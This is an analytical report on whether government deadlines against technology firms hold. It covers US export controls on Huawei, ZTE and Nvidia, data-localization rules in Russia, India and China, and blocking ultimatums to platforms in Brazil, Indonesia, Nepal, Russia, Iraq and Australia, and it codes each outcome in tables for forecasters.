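The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) explains the decision. The bureau had received 25 comments. The 13 from companies and trade associations all supported the licence, and many asked the bureau to extend it by 3 to 18 months or make it permanent. They argued that replacing equipment takes time and money, that phones without software updates are a security risk, and that the pandemic was already straining networks. The other 12, from individuals or anonymous writers, mostly wanted the licence to end immediately.

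The bureau did not fully side with either group. It defended the licence as a way to give companies time to find other suppliers, but said it had never meant the whole licence to be permanent. It also agreed with the companies that repeated short extensions created needless burdens, and gave this as a reason to stop extending the licence. Congress had meanwhile approved $1 billion to help rural carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. This weakened the main argument for waiting, although the bureau admitted that replacing the equipment was technically difficult.

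Only the permission for security research and for reporting flaws became permanent. The permissions to maintain existing networks and support existing phones, which most customers depended on, ended on the announced date. "Took effect" is therefore the better code for this deadline, although it could arguably count as "withdrawn" because the government softened the restriction slightly. The permanent permission did not begin until 17 August, so for three days suppliers had no general permission even for security research.

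The restriction on these dealings therefore took effect 360 days late. A rural carrier in 2019 could not reliably use the original date to predict when support would end, but it would also have been wrong to expect the extensions to continue forever.

### The wider ban on Huawei

The extensions covered only the listed activities. Throughout the fifteen months, suppliers still needed an individual licence for anything else, including parts for new phones and networks. The department also added 46 Huawei affiliates to the ban on the day of the first extension and another 38 in August 2020, which brought the total to 152, according to Thompson Hine.

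On 15 May 2020, the day of the last extension, the department began to restrict chips made abroad with American technology. The first version of the rule covered chips that Huawei had designed. Three months later the department widened it to chips designed by others, because Huawei could otherwise have bought those.

The May rule gave chipmakers a grace period, until 14 September 2020, to ship orders already in production. One commenter asked for an extension to 15 November. The bureau refused, and the grace period ended on schedule. The bureau said that it had consulted many producers about the length of the grace period and that no others had asked for more time.

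The same office was thus postponing one Huawei deadline while enforcing another. The most likely explanation is that the two deadlines affected different groups. Ending the licence threatened phone service in rural America, and every business that commented wanted it to continue. The grace period mattered mainly to foreign chipmakers, who had helped to set its length. Two deadlines are too few to prove this explanation, but a forecaster can usually find out how many domestic customers are at risk.

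### The Affiliates Rule and the truce with China

A company on the Entity List could try to avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. On 29 September 2025 the bureau closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. The rule took effect immediately, although a temporary licence exempted some dealings in allied countries and with certain joint ventures.

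The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. The Treasury Secretary announced its suspension in a television interview on 30 October, which ArentFox Schiff (2025) noted with some surprise because the rule belonged to a different department. The suspension was part of a trade deal in which China agreed to suspend its own new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, for the same year. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American suspension covered the whole rule, including subsidiaries of listed companies that had nothing to do with China.

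The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the controls from the regulations and, in the same document, put them back from 10 November 2026, so the rule was set to return without further action. Egan and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, advised companies to spend the year finding out who owned their customers, and pointed to the rule's support in both parties.

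Under the 2025 notice, the suspension would end "absent a future extension", which the Bureau of Industry and Security could issue without having to consult anyone, as with the Huawei licence. On 5 November 2026, five days before the controls were due back, the bureau filed a short rule that extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no policy reason for the change.

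China moved its dates at almost the same time:

- On 9 November it extended the suspension of its controls on certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology to 10 January, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).
- The same day it gave two more months to 16 American organisations that it had barred in April 2025 from receiving dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters still have to apply for permission, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).
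- A ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and other manufacturers use, was due to return after 27 November. China suspended it until 27 January, as 王 (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*.

*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments were preparing for an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. Each government's suspension gives the other a reason to keep its own. If the United States had let the Affiliates Rule return in November, China would probably have let its mineral controls return too. A forecaster should therefore treat all these dates as one question about the truce. The table leaves out the Chinese dates because including them would count a single decision several times.

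### Chip plants in China and the AI diffusion rule

Two other cases from 2025 gave companies several months' notice, with opposite results.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC make chips at plants in China and had standing permission to bring in American equipment without applying for a licence each time. At the end of August 2025, the Commerce Department announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose this permission on 31 December. A few days later, TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose it on the same date.

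The permissions ended on schedule and the companies now needed licences, so the deadline held in the sense used here. The plants kept running, though. The department had said from the start that it intended to license their normal operation, but not expansion or upgrades, and around the new year all three companies received annual licences for 2026.

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world and limited how many each country could buy. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and had told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

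The rule is better described as withdrawn than as paused, because the department rejected it outright and promised a different one, although formal repeal was to follow later. The change of president was the obvious warning sign, since the new administration had not chosen the rule or the date and could abandon both without admitting a mistake.

### Measures that applied at once

The government gave no notice at all in two of its best-known actions against technology companies, and it reversed both within months.

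ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. As part of the settlement, the Commerce Department suspended a seven-year ban on American exports to the company. It activated the ban on 15 April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved. ZTE depended on American chips, and on 9 May it said its main operations had stopped. After Trump intervened, ZTE agreed in June to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days.

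Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for China, to comply with earlier US limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. The government issued the first licences in August, when Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of the revenue. The licence requirement stayed in force, but the case is coded "reversed" because the government had stopped using the requirement to block the sales.

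The Affiliates Rule and Huawei's original listing also applied without notice. Of these four measures, only the Huawei listing was still working as intended a year later, and the department had made exceptions to it within four days. Acting at once therefore does not prevent a retreat. When companies have notice, they can push for a delay before they lose anything. Without notice, the bargaining happens after the damage has begun, which can strengthen the government's position. ZTE paid heavily to have its ban lifted, and the Affiliates Rule helped to secure a pause in China's rare earth controls.

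Three reversals in four cases still do not give a usable rate, since these cases are famous partly because the government reversed them. The government also added the 152 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List without notice, and those listings attracted far less attention.

### The coded deadlines

The table lists measures imposed without notice separately at the bottom. They are not deadlines, because nobody could have forecast whether they would start on time. Counting them would make enforcement look firmer, since seven of fourteen dates would have held instead of three of ten.

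The ten counted deadlines belong to five disputes. The end of Huawei's licence and the end of the grace period for chips are separate disputes because they concerned different products and suppliers. The five postponed Huawei deadlines count as "standing" because the restriction was in force a year after each of them, although in the first case it had taken effect only six days earlier. The table gives no later status for the chip plants or the AI diffusion rule, because finding it would require tracing the department's licences and chip rules through 2026. It also omits the Affiliates Rule's new January deadline, which is still open.

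| Deadline | Firm and demand | Outcome within 30 days | Status a year later, or on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2019 | Huawei: end of temporary licence | Postponed | Standing |
| 18 November 2019 | Huawei: end of temporary licence | Postponed | Standing |
| 16 February 2020 | Huawei: end of temporary licence | Postponed | Standing |
| 1 April 2020 | Huawei: end of temporary licence | Postponed | Standing |
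| 15 May 2020 | Huawei: end of temporary licence | Postponed | Standing |
| 13 August 2020 | Huawei: end of temporary licence | Took effect | Standing |
| 14 September 2020 | Huawei: end of grace period for foreign-made chips | Took effect | Standing |
| 15 May 2025 | Exporters of AI chips: AI diffusion rule | Withdrawn | Not coded |
| 31 December 2025 | Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC: end of standing permission for plants in China | Took effect | Not coded |
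| 10 November 2026 | Exporters: return of the Affiliates Rule | Postponed | Unresolved |
| 15 April 2018 | ZTE: export ban | Not counted (no notice) | Reversed |
| 16 May 2019 | Huawei: Entity List | Not counted (no notice) | Standing |
| 9 April 2025 | Nvidia: licence requirement for the H20 | Not counted (no notice) | Reversed |
| 29 September 2025 | Exporters: Affiliates Rule | Not counted (no notice) | Reversed |

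## Deadlines to store data inside a country

Data localization rules require companies to keep information about a country's residents on servers inside that country. It is much harder to tell whether a company has obeyed such a rule than whether Huawei's licence had expired, which anyone could check in the Commerce Department's notices. Governments have also been slow to punish companies that miss these deadlines, so a company that has not been penalized a month after the date can still be penalized later. Russia blocked LinkedIn more than 14 months after its law took effect, and India restricted American Express two and a half years after its deadline.

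### Why compliance is hard to observe

Russia's law requires companies to record, store and update Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside the country, on servers they own or rent. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the law does not explicitly stop companies from also processing the data abroad, as long as a copy stays in Russia. Users therefore cannot tell by looking at a website whether its owner has complied.

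The regulator, Roskomnadzor, estimated that the law covered 2.6 million companies and planned about 300 inspections for the rest of 2015. In *Russia's New Personal Data Law Will Be Hard to Implement, Experts Say* (Litvinova, 2015), Russia's internet ombudsman, Dmitry Marinichev, said that officials had no technical means of checking where a company kept its data and would have to read its documents and take its word. Inspectors planned to ask only for a hosting contract with a Russian provider, according to Global Voices' *Russia Says Twitter Doesn’t Need to Comply With Its New Data-Localization Law* (2015). Such a contract shows that a company has rented a server, but not what it keeps there.

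Official lists of compliant companies are not reliable. Elterman's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia* notes that Microsoft passed an inspection in 2016, and in August 2021 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, named both Microsoft and Apple among the companies that had begun to comply. Nine months later it opened a case against Apple for refusing to store data in Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Airbnb, Apple, Google, Pinterest, Twitch face fines in Russia* (2022). РИА Новости's *Microsoft оштрафовали за отказ локализовать данные российских пользователей* (2026) reported that a Moscow court fined Microsoft 3.5 million roubles for the same offence in August 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies moved data out again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 or the regulator was too generous in 2021.

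### Russia's law begins without the largest firms

The Russian parliament passed the law in July 2014 with a start date of 1 September 2016. On 31 December 2014 President Putin signed an amendment that moved the start date a year earlier, according to Hogan Lovells' *Russia Changes Effective Date of Data Localization Law to September 2015*. In the American cases, all the dates that changed moved later.

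In July 2015, Putin said he would discuss with his ministers whether to extend the new deadline of 1 September. O'Donoghue (2015) reported in *Russia thinks about extending deadline for data localisation* that Roskomnadzor still intended to start its audits on that date, and had published a survey in which 54 percent of internet businesses said they were ready and 19 percent said they were not. The law took effect on 1 September as planned.

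Roskomnadzor gave the largest American firms more time, telling Facebook, Google and Twitter that it would not check on them until at least January 2016. Its spokesman, Vadim Ampelonsky, admitted that the agency did not yet have the resources to take on companies of that size, according to Data Protection Report's *Russia's data localization requirements delayed for Facebook, Google and Twitter* (2015). The agency would start with small and medium-sized firms that had offices in Russia. Facebook had said in the last week of August that it would not move its data. Roskomnadzor had exempted Twitter in July on the ground that it did not hold personal data, but Global Voices' *Russia Changes Its Mind, Asks Twitter to Store Russian User Data Locally* (2015) reported that the agency had reversed its position by November.

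Almost immediately, on 9 September, Roskomnadzor announced that it had blocked an online database about more than 1.5 million Russians. JD Supra (2015) took this as a sign that the agency would enforce the new law vigorously. But the law also created a blacklist for ordinary privacy violations, and the site was probably blocked for one of those. A few months later, a Roskomnadzor official said that all 104 websites then on the blacklist had broken general privacy rules unrelated to localization, according to Hogan Lovells' *Russia Releases Data Localization Inspection Plan for 2016*. By then, inspections had led to three fines for violating the localization requirement.

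Hogan Lovells' *Russian Data Localization Update* (2016) gives Roskomnadzor's figures for the first year. The agency carried out 954 planned inspections and 82 others and found 1,822 violations of data protection law, of which 23 concerned localization. It found eight more localization violations through other monitoring. In every case it gave the company six months to fix the violation. Roskomnadzor concluded that nearly all companies were complying. That is hard to accept, because it had not inspected the companies that openly refused to comply and had mostly reviewed paperwork at the rest.

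### Why Russia blocked LinkedIn

On 4 August 2016 a Moscow district court ruled that Roskomnadzor should block LinkedIn. The court used WHOIS, a public directory of who owns internet addresses, to infer that LinkedIn's servers were all in the United States. It also found that the company collected data about people who had never registered. The Moscow City Court upheld the ruling on 10 November, and on 17 November Roskomnadzor put LinkedIn on the blacklist and ordered telecoms companies to cut it off.

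Many other large foreign sites had no Russian servers, so people looked for other reasons why Russia singled out LinkedIn. Most pointed to its size. It had about 5 million users in Russia, against 8 million for Twitter and 22 million for Facebook, according to Smith (2016), in *LinkedIn Could Soon Be Blocked in Russia*. "No one will stand up for LinkedIn," the entrepreneur David Homak told Suvorova (2016), in *Russia Turns the Switch off on LinkedIn*. He thought Roskomnadzor's superiors would have scolded it for blocking Facebook or Twitter. This explanation fits what happened over the next few years, but it can't be complete. Twitter was not much bigger than LinkedIn, and in 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram, a messaging app far more popular than LinkedIn, in a separate dispute.

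Roskomnadzor blamed LinkedIn for not communicating with it. Ampelonsky said the agency met Facebook and Twitter at least twice a year, but LinkedIn had no representative in Moscow and had not answered its questions. According to Hunton (2016), LinkedIn replied that the agency had written to its American office instead of the Irish company responsible for users outside the United States. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Russia Steps Up Enforcement of Data-Localization Law* (2016), understood that Roskomnadzor had refused to meet LinkedIn before the ruling. Elterman adds that LinkedIn was not on the 2016 inspection plan, and that the agency picked it after studying the market and a 2012 data breach. The breach does little to explain the timing, since it happened four years earlier.

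German Klimenko, Putin's adviser on the internet, suggested that the block might serve as a "signal" to larger companies. Some observers also thought Roskomnadzor wanted more leverage in its talks with them. If so, the block did not persuade Facebook and Twitter, which had still not moved their data five years later. It may have persuaded less prominent companies.

The available penalties also affected enforcement. Until December 2019 the maximum fine for breaking the localization rule was 5,000 roubles, well under $100, so in 2016 a block was the only penalty a large company would notice. Once fines could reach millions of roubles, officials had an alternative to blocking that did not anger users. According to The Moscow Times, Deputy Communications Minister Alexei Volin argued in January 2020 that people can get around a ban, "but if the company works [in Russia], it'll have to pay".

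Higher fines explain why Russia used them against Facebook and Twitter from 2020 onward, but not why it left both companies alone from 2016 to 2018. The most likely reasons for that are their popularity and their regular meetings with officials. With only one blocked network to compare them with, there is no way to tell which reason mattered more.

### Successive dates for Facebook and Twitter

After LinkedIn, Russia also threatened to ban Facebook, but Facebook was still online at the end of 2018. In September 2017 Roskomnadzor's head, Alexander Zharov, warned that there were "no exceptions" to the law and that Russia could ban Facebook the following year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Censors Eye Facebook Ban in 2018* (2017). In April 2018, a day after the agency began trying to block Telegram, he promised to inspect Facebook by the end of the year. The attempt to block Telegram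 failed, and people kept using it.

The agency then wrote to Facebook and Twitter on 17 December 2018, and Zharov said he expected "a legally meaningful reply" by 17 January, as Kyiv Post's *Roskomnadzor* reported. The companies replied, but officials considered their answers perfunctory. In April 2019 a court fined each company 3,000 roubles, about $47, which Meduza's *A Moscow court fines Facebook about 50 bucks* (2019) describes as the lowest fine the law allowed.

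A few days after the second fine, Zharov gave both companies nine more months to move their data and said he hoped Russia would not end up blocking them, according to The Moscow Times' *Twitter, Facebook Have 9 Months to Comply With Data Law* (2019). The new deadline was 31 January 2020. Meanwhile, parliament raised the maximum fine for repeat offenders to 18 million roubles, or about $290,000.

This time the regulator opened proceedings on the day of the deadline, and on 13 February the court fined Facebook and Twitter 4 million roubles each, about $63,000 (RFE/RL, 2020). Twitter appealed and lost in March (Meduza, *Moscow court upholds 4-million-ruble fine against Twitter*, 2020), and neither company moved its data.

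The next deadline came more than a year later. On 26 May 2021 Roskomnadzor's deputy head said that foreign social networks had until 1 July to store Russian users' data in Russia. Meduza's *Roskomnadzor orders Twitter and Facebook to localize Russian users’ data* reports that he also said more than 600 companies had already done so. By August the agency was saying "almost 600", according to Cimpanu's *WhatsApp, Facebook, and Twitter fined for not storing user data inside Russia*. TASS, the state news agency, described them as about 600 representative offices of foreign companies. The share of such companies that complied is unknown, because nobody published how many the law covered. Most of the 2.6 million companies under the law are not foreign firms with Russian offices.

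On 26 August, 56 days after the deadline, the court fined Twitter 17 million roubles, Facebook 15 million and the messaging service WhatsApp 4 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fines U.S. Web Giants for Breaching Data Storage Law* (2021). Facebook's fine was about $200,000, roughly its revenue per minute that year. Facebook had paid its 2020 fine. According to Global Voices' *Russian court issues bigger fines to social media companies* (2021), Twitter had not paid its own, and neither company had a Russian legal entity from which the state could easily collect.

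Russia imposed the penalty 13 days after the deadline in 2020 and 56 days after it in 2021. The two cases are coded differently because only the first falls within the 30-day limit. The longer delay hardly shows that Russia had become more lenient, since the later fines were about four times as large. Such gaps matter little for predicting whether Russia will fine a company at all, but predicting the month of a fine requires knowing how busy the court is.

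Russia blocked Facebook and Twitter in March 2022 in a dispute over content, and it has continued to fine other companies under the localization law. In July 2022 WhatsApp was fined 18 million roubles, the maximum for a repeat offence, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia fines WhatsApp* (2022). In August 2026, almost eleven years after the law took effect, the court fined Google 3.8 million roubles and also fined Microsoft that day. It also fined the Cypriot operator of CrushOn AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, according to РИА Новости's *Суд оштрафовал Google за отказ локализовать данные россиян* (2026).

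### India's rule for payment data

India took even longer to act but got what it wanted. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, told payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India, and gave them until 15 October. The rule was stricter than Russia's because keeping a local copy was not enough. It was also easier to check, since each company had to report on its compliance and submit an outside auditor's report by the end of the year.

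Foreign card networks asked for more time, and the bank refused to move the date. The deadline passed in October without any public penalty against them. In June 2019 the bank clarified that companies could process payments abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back to India within a day.

On 23 April 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred American Express and Diners Club from signing up new Indian customers from 1 May, because they had not complied with its data-storage rule. In July it imposed the same restriction on Mastercard, starting on 22 July. Existing cardholders were not affected, but banks that issued Mastercard's cards had to offer new customers a rival network. The first restrictions began 929 days after the original deadline.

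India's central bank lifted each restriction once it was satisfied that the company stored its data properly. It lifted the one on Diners Club in November 2021, Mastercard in June 2022 and American Express in August 2022. Russia's fines did not get Facebook or Twitter to comply, probably because losing all new customers in a market as large as India costs a card network far more than a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars. The central bank also licenses the card companies and could stop them from taking new customers by order, without going to court each time.

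By early 2021 the bank had not extended the deadline or softened its demand that data stay in India. That was one good reason to think it might still enforce the rule, though a forecaster could easily have concluded that it wouldn't. A regulator that says nothing after a missed deadline may have given up, or it may still be reviewing audit reports.

### China's deadline for data transfers

China's main rules on this subject control when companies may send data abroad. From 1 September 2022, a company that had exported personal data on at least 100,000 people since the start of the previous year needed the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, to approve a security assessment. Companies that were already exporting data had until the end of February 2023 to comply. Those below the thresholds could usually sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it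 with the regulator, and they had until 30 November 2023 to do so.

The regulator did not postpone either date. But on 28 September 2023, two months before the second, it published a draft that would exempt many companies. The final version took effect on 22 March 2024. It dropped the paperwork for most companies that exported non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year, and for transfers needed for purposes such as booking a hotel or managing staff. The threshold for a security assessment rose to a million people, or 10,000 if the data was sensitive.

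A small exporter that ignored the November deadline would have been breaking the law for less than four months before the duty ended. Waiting was a gamble, but the draft made it reasonable to consider, because a published proposal to weaken a rule is much better evidence about the rule's future than a company's hope that officials will relent.

### The coded deadlines

The table has seven counted deadlines from four disputes. Four of the deadlines took effect and three lapsed. Three of the four that took effect are broad rules, which have an easier standard to meet. Of the four deadlines aimed at particular companies, only the January 2020 deadline took effect.

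India's rule is a borderline case. It applied to a whole industry, so it could count as having taken effect in October 2018. The table instead records it as lapsed for the three card networks, because the central bank supervised a limited number of companies and each had to report separately. As a result, the count omits companies that complied on time, which makes the Indian deadline look weaker than it was.

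A lapsed deadline is "standing" if the government imposed the penalty within a year of the date, and "unresolved" if it did not. The January 2019 date counts because failing to supply the information carried its own fine. Zharov's threat to ban Facebook in 2018 does not count because he never named a day. The July 2021 row does not cover Google, which the court fined 3 million roubles that month, because the announced date was for social networks. Someone who thinks the date also applied to Google could add a deadline that held.

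The last four rows are late penalties. Counting them as new deadlines would record a single missed date as both a failure and a success. Diners Club and Mastercard are marked "reversed", like ZTE, because the bank lifted its restrictions on them within a year, although it did so after they had complied.

| Deadline | Firm and demand | Outcome within 30 days | Status a year later, or on 6 December 2026 |
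|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2015 | All companies with Russian users' data: store it in Russia | Took effect | Standing |
| 17 January 2019 | Facebook and Twitter: report where Russian data is stored | Lapsed | Standing |
| 31 January 2020 | Facebook and Twitter: store data in Russia | Took effect | Standing |
| 1 July 2021 | Facebook and Twitter: store data in Russia | Lapsed | Standing |
| 15 October 2018 | American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard: store payment data only in India | Lapsed | Unresolved |
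| 28 February 2023 | Large exporters of data from China: security assessment | Took effect | Standing |
| 30 November 2023 | Smaller exporters of data from China: standard contract | Took effect | Standing |
| 17 November 2016 | LinkedIn: block in Russia | Not counted (late penalty) | Standing |
| 1 May 2021 | American Express: no new Indian customers | Not counted (late penalty) | Standing |
| 1 May 2021 | Diners Club: no new Indian customers | Not counted (late penalty) | Reversed |
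| 22 July 2021 | Mastercard: no new Indian customers | Not counted (late penalty) | Reversed |

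## Ultimatums to social networks and messaging services

Governments often give social networks and messaging apps much less notice than Russia and India gave companies over data storage. A judge or regulator tells the company to remove a post, name a local representative or register, and threatens to block the service if it doesn't comply within a set period, which can be as short as an hour. The table at the end of this section includes twelve ultimatums with about six weeks' notice or less. Governments blocked services after six of them, companies gave in after five, and a government postponed once. In four of the five blocks with a clear later history, users had all or most of the services back within six weeks.

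### Brazil's judges

Brazil accounts for six of the twelve. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of the Supreme Court, issued five of them.

His first three were against Telegram, which gave in each time:

- In February 2022 he gave it 24 hours to block three accounts linked to Allan dos Santos, a blogger allied with President Bolsonaro, or face a 48-hour suspension.
- In March he ordered a full suspension because Telegram had ignored other court orders. Its founder, Pavel Durov, apologised and said the company had missed the court's emails. Moraes allowed another 24 hours for the remaining demands, which included naming a representative in Brazil. Telegram met them on 20 March, and he revoked the suspension before it began.
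- In May 2023 Telegram sent its Brazilian users a message attacking a bill on online disinformation. Moraes gave it one hour to delete the message and send a correction, and threatened a 72-hour suspension.

In April 2023, a federal judge in a lower court suspended Telegram after it handed over only part of the data the judge wanted on members of neo-Nazi chat groups. Three days later, an appeals judge restored the service because the suspension was disproportionate, but kept the daily fine. Telegram had still not handed over the rest of the data.

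X, formerly Twitter, was a much bigger test of whether Brazil would enforce its deadlines. In April 2024 Moraes began investigating its owner, Elon Musk, who had said he would restore accounts that the Supreme Court had ordered closed. X shut its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. On 28 August Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative or be blocked in Brazil. The court posted the order on X because the company had nobody left in the country to receive it.

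X let the deadline pass. Moraes ordered the block on 30 August, and internet providers began cutting X off overnight. He also threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (almost $9,000) a day for anyone who got around the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, upheld the block unanimously. X then named a representative, blocked the disputed accounts and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines, all of which it had refused to do before. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it.

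In February 2025, Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes gave the video site Rumble 48 hours to name a legal representative in Brazil. When Rumble did not, he ordered internet providers to block it.

Moraes's threats are easy to believe because he sets the deadline, decides whether the company has met it and orders the block himself. TikTok's sale, by contrast, also needed the Chinese government's approval.

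### Registration in Indonesia and Nepal

In November 2017, Indonesia's communications ministry threatened to block WhatsApp unless obscene animated images were removed from the app within 48 hours. Tenor, the outside company that supplied the images, filtered them, and the ministry dropped the threat.

The ministry's 2020 registration rule covered far more companies. It required online services used in Indonesia to register with the government and accept its orders to remove content. The first deadline was 24 May 2021, but three days earlier the ministry amended the rule and tied the deadline to the launch of a new licensing system. In June 2022 it announced that registration would close on 20 July.

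Most of the largest platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google, Twitter, TikTok and Netflix, registered around the deadline, and several waited until the last days. Critics had warned that the rule would let officials demand the removal of almost anything. The ministry sent written warnings to companies that had still not registered, and on 30 July it blocked services including Yahoo, PayPal and the games stores Steam and Epic Games.

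The PayPal block immediately cut freelancers off from their money, so the ministry reopened the service the next day to allow withdrawals. Steam, Yahoo and PayPal were all available again within days as the companies dealt with their registrations. The ministry had imposed the blocks only to make the companies register, so it achieved its aim even though it lifted them.

On 28 August 2025, Nepal's government gave social media companies seven days to register and name a local contact. TikTok, the messaging app Viber and three smaller services had already registered. TikTok had good reason to, since Nepal had banned it without notice in November 2023 and kept the ban for nine months. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X did not register, and on 4 September the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms.

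Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and the wealth that politicians' children displayed online. On 8 September they protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted its block on social media that night, after four days. Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, while protesters burned government buildings. The block set off the protests but was not their only cause, so the episode is weak evidence that such blocks usually bring down governments.

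Meta and Google registered in Indonesia but let Nepal's deadline pass. The most obvious explanation is that Indonesia has roughly nine times as many people, which makes losing access far more expensive. Nepal then blocked nearly every popular network at once. We don't know how Indonesians would have reacted to such a block, because the most popular services there had registered.

### Russia's two attempts

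In March 2018 Roskomnadzor gave Telegram 15 days to hand its encryption keys to the security service. Telegram refused, and a court approved a block on 13 April. Roskomnadzor began the block three days later, 12 days after the deadline. It lasted until June 2020, so it counts as having lasted a year, even though people kept using Telegram throughout.

Roskomnadzor started with a milder penalty for Twitter. It slowed the service down on 10 March 2021, complaining that Twitter had left up thousands of banned posts, and six days later threatened to block it within a month. In early April it moved the deadline to 15 May. On 17 May it announced that Twitter had removed 91 percent of the posts and would not be blocked. It stopped slowing Twitter on fixed-line connections but kept slowing it on mobile phones.

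This was the only postponement among the twelve ultimatums. Slowing the site had already hurt the company, so Roskomnadzor could wait without appearing to have given up.

### Iraq blocks first and sets the deadline afterwards

Iraq blocked Telegram for a week in August 2023 over leaks of official and personal data. A 2026 block seemed to be ending on 9 May, when the regulator, the Communications and Media Commission, said the service could resume. According to EconoTimes' *Iraq Orders Telegram Access Block With 30-Day Compliance Deadline* (2026), Telegram's management had promised to meet Iraq's requirements on content and user protection, but the communications ministry still had technical work to do.

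On 16 November the commission ordered another block, on the prime minister's instructions, and gave Telegram 30 days to settle its legal status. It accused the company of failing to deal with unlawful content or cooperate with the authorities. The order did not say when the block would begin, but *Telegram Access Suspended in Iraq* (Lee, 2026) reports that Telegram was already inaccessible three days later. Jordan announced a block of Telegram on the same day as Iraq's order.

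The 30 days run out on 16 December. The government blocked Telegram first, so it makes little sense to ask whether it will carry out its threat. It is also unclear what would happen on the 16th. EconoTimes points out that the commission did not promise to restore access if Telegram complied, or set a date for another decision. A more useful forecasting question is whether Iraqis will be able to use Telegram again by a given day.

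Durov does not sound ready to settle. Kommersant's *Дуров сообщил о второй за год блокировке Telegram в Ираке* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was Iraq's second block in a year and that Telegram would not censor free political speech, regardless of any requests. His statement is not conclusive, because in 2022 he apologised to Brazil's Supreme Court and complied with its demands. But a new settlement could also fail, since the promises Telegram made to Iraq in the spring did not keep it online for long.

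### Australia's minimum-age law

Australia gave platforms about a year to prepare for its ban on accounts for children under 16. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep those children from holding accounts: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Platforms that don't comply risk fines rather than a block. The maximum fine was still A$49.5 million in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

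Australia kept to its deadline, and the platforms acted on it. They removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, published by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Meta had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by August, using AI to look for clues such as birthday parties and school grades in people's posts.

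These totals make the law look more effective than it was, partly because one child can have several accounts. In an eSafety survey, part of a two-year evaluation, the share of children with an account fell only from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The second figure comes from 803 children aged 10 to 15 surveyed in March and April 2026. Of them, 81.5 percent had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Not all of that use broke the rules, since the law restricts accounts and anyone can watch YouTube without one.

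Penalties have been slow to follow. In March the regulator, eSafety, expressed "significant concerns" about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (*Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). It expected to decide on enforcement by the middle of 2026 (Mediaweek, *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice*, 2026). By 20 October it had not filed a case. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said the commissioner was using new powers to prepare one against all five services (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026).

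Meanwhile, the government had proposed in June to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and to let the regulator demand documents from platforms and from companies that check ages for them, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August. McGuirk's *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that on 25 November Parliament passed a separate law that requires platforms to prevent foreseeable harm, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue. Higher maximum fines may worry companies, but they do not show that the regulator is any closer to collecting one. The regulator has cited a $650,000 fine against X as proof of its authority, but FBC News, a Fijian broadcaster, notes that the fine was for withholding information in a matter unrelated to the age limit.

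The High Court could still strike down the law. On 3 and 4 November it heard challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group. Both argue that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. A ruling against the law after 10 December 2026 would come too late to change the one-year code.

### Why short ultimatums seem to hold

After eleven of the twelve short ultimatums, either the government acted or the company gave in first. This happened with only six of the nineteen American deadlines to sell or stop operating. Short notice is probably not the main reason for the difference.

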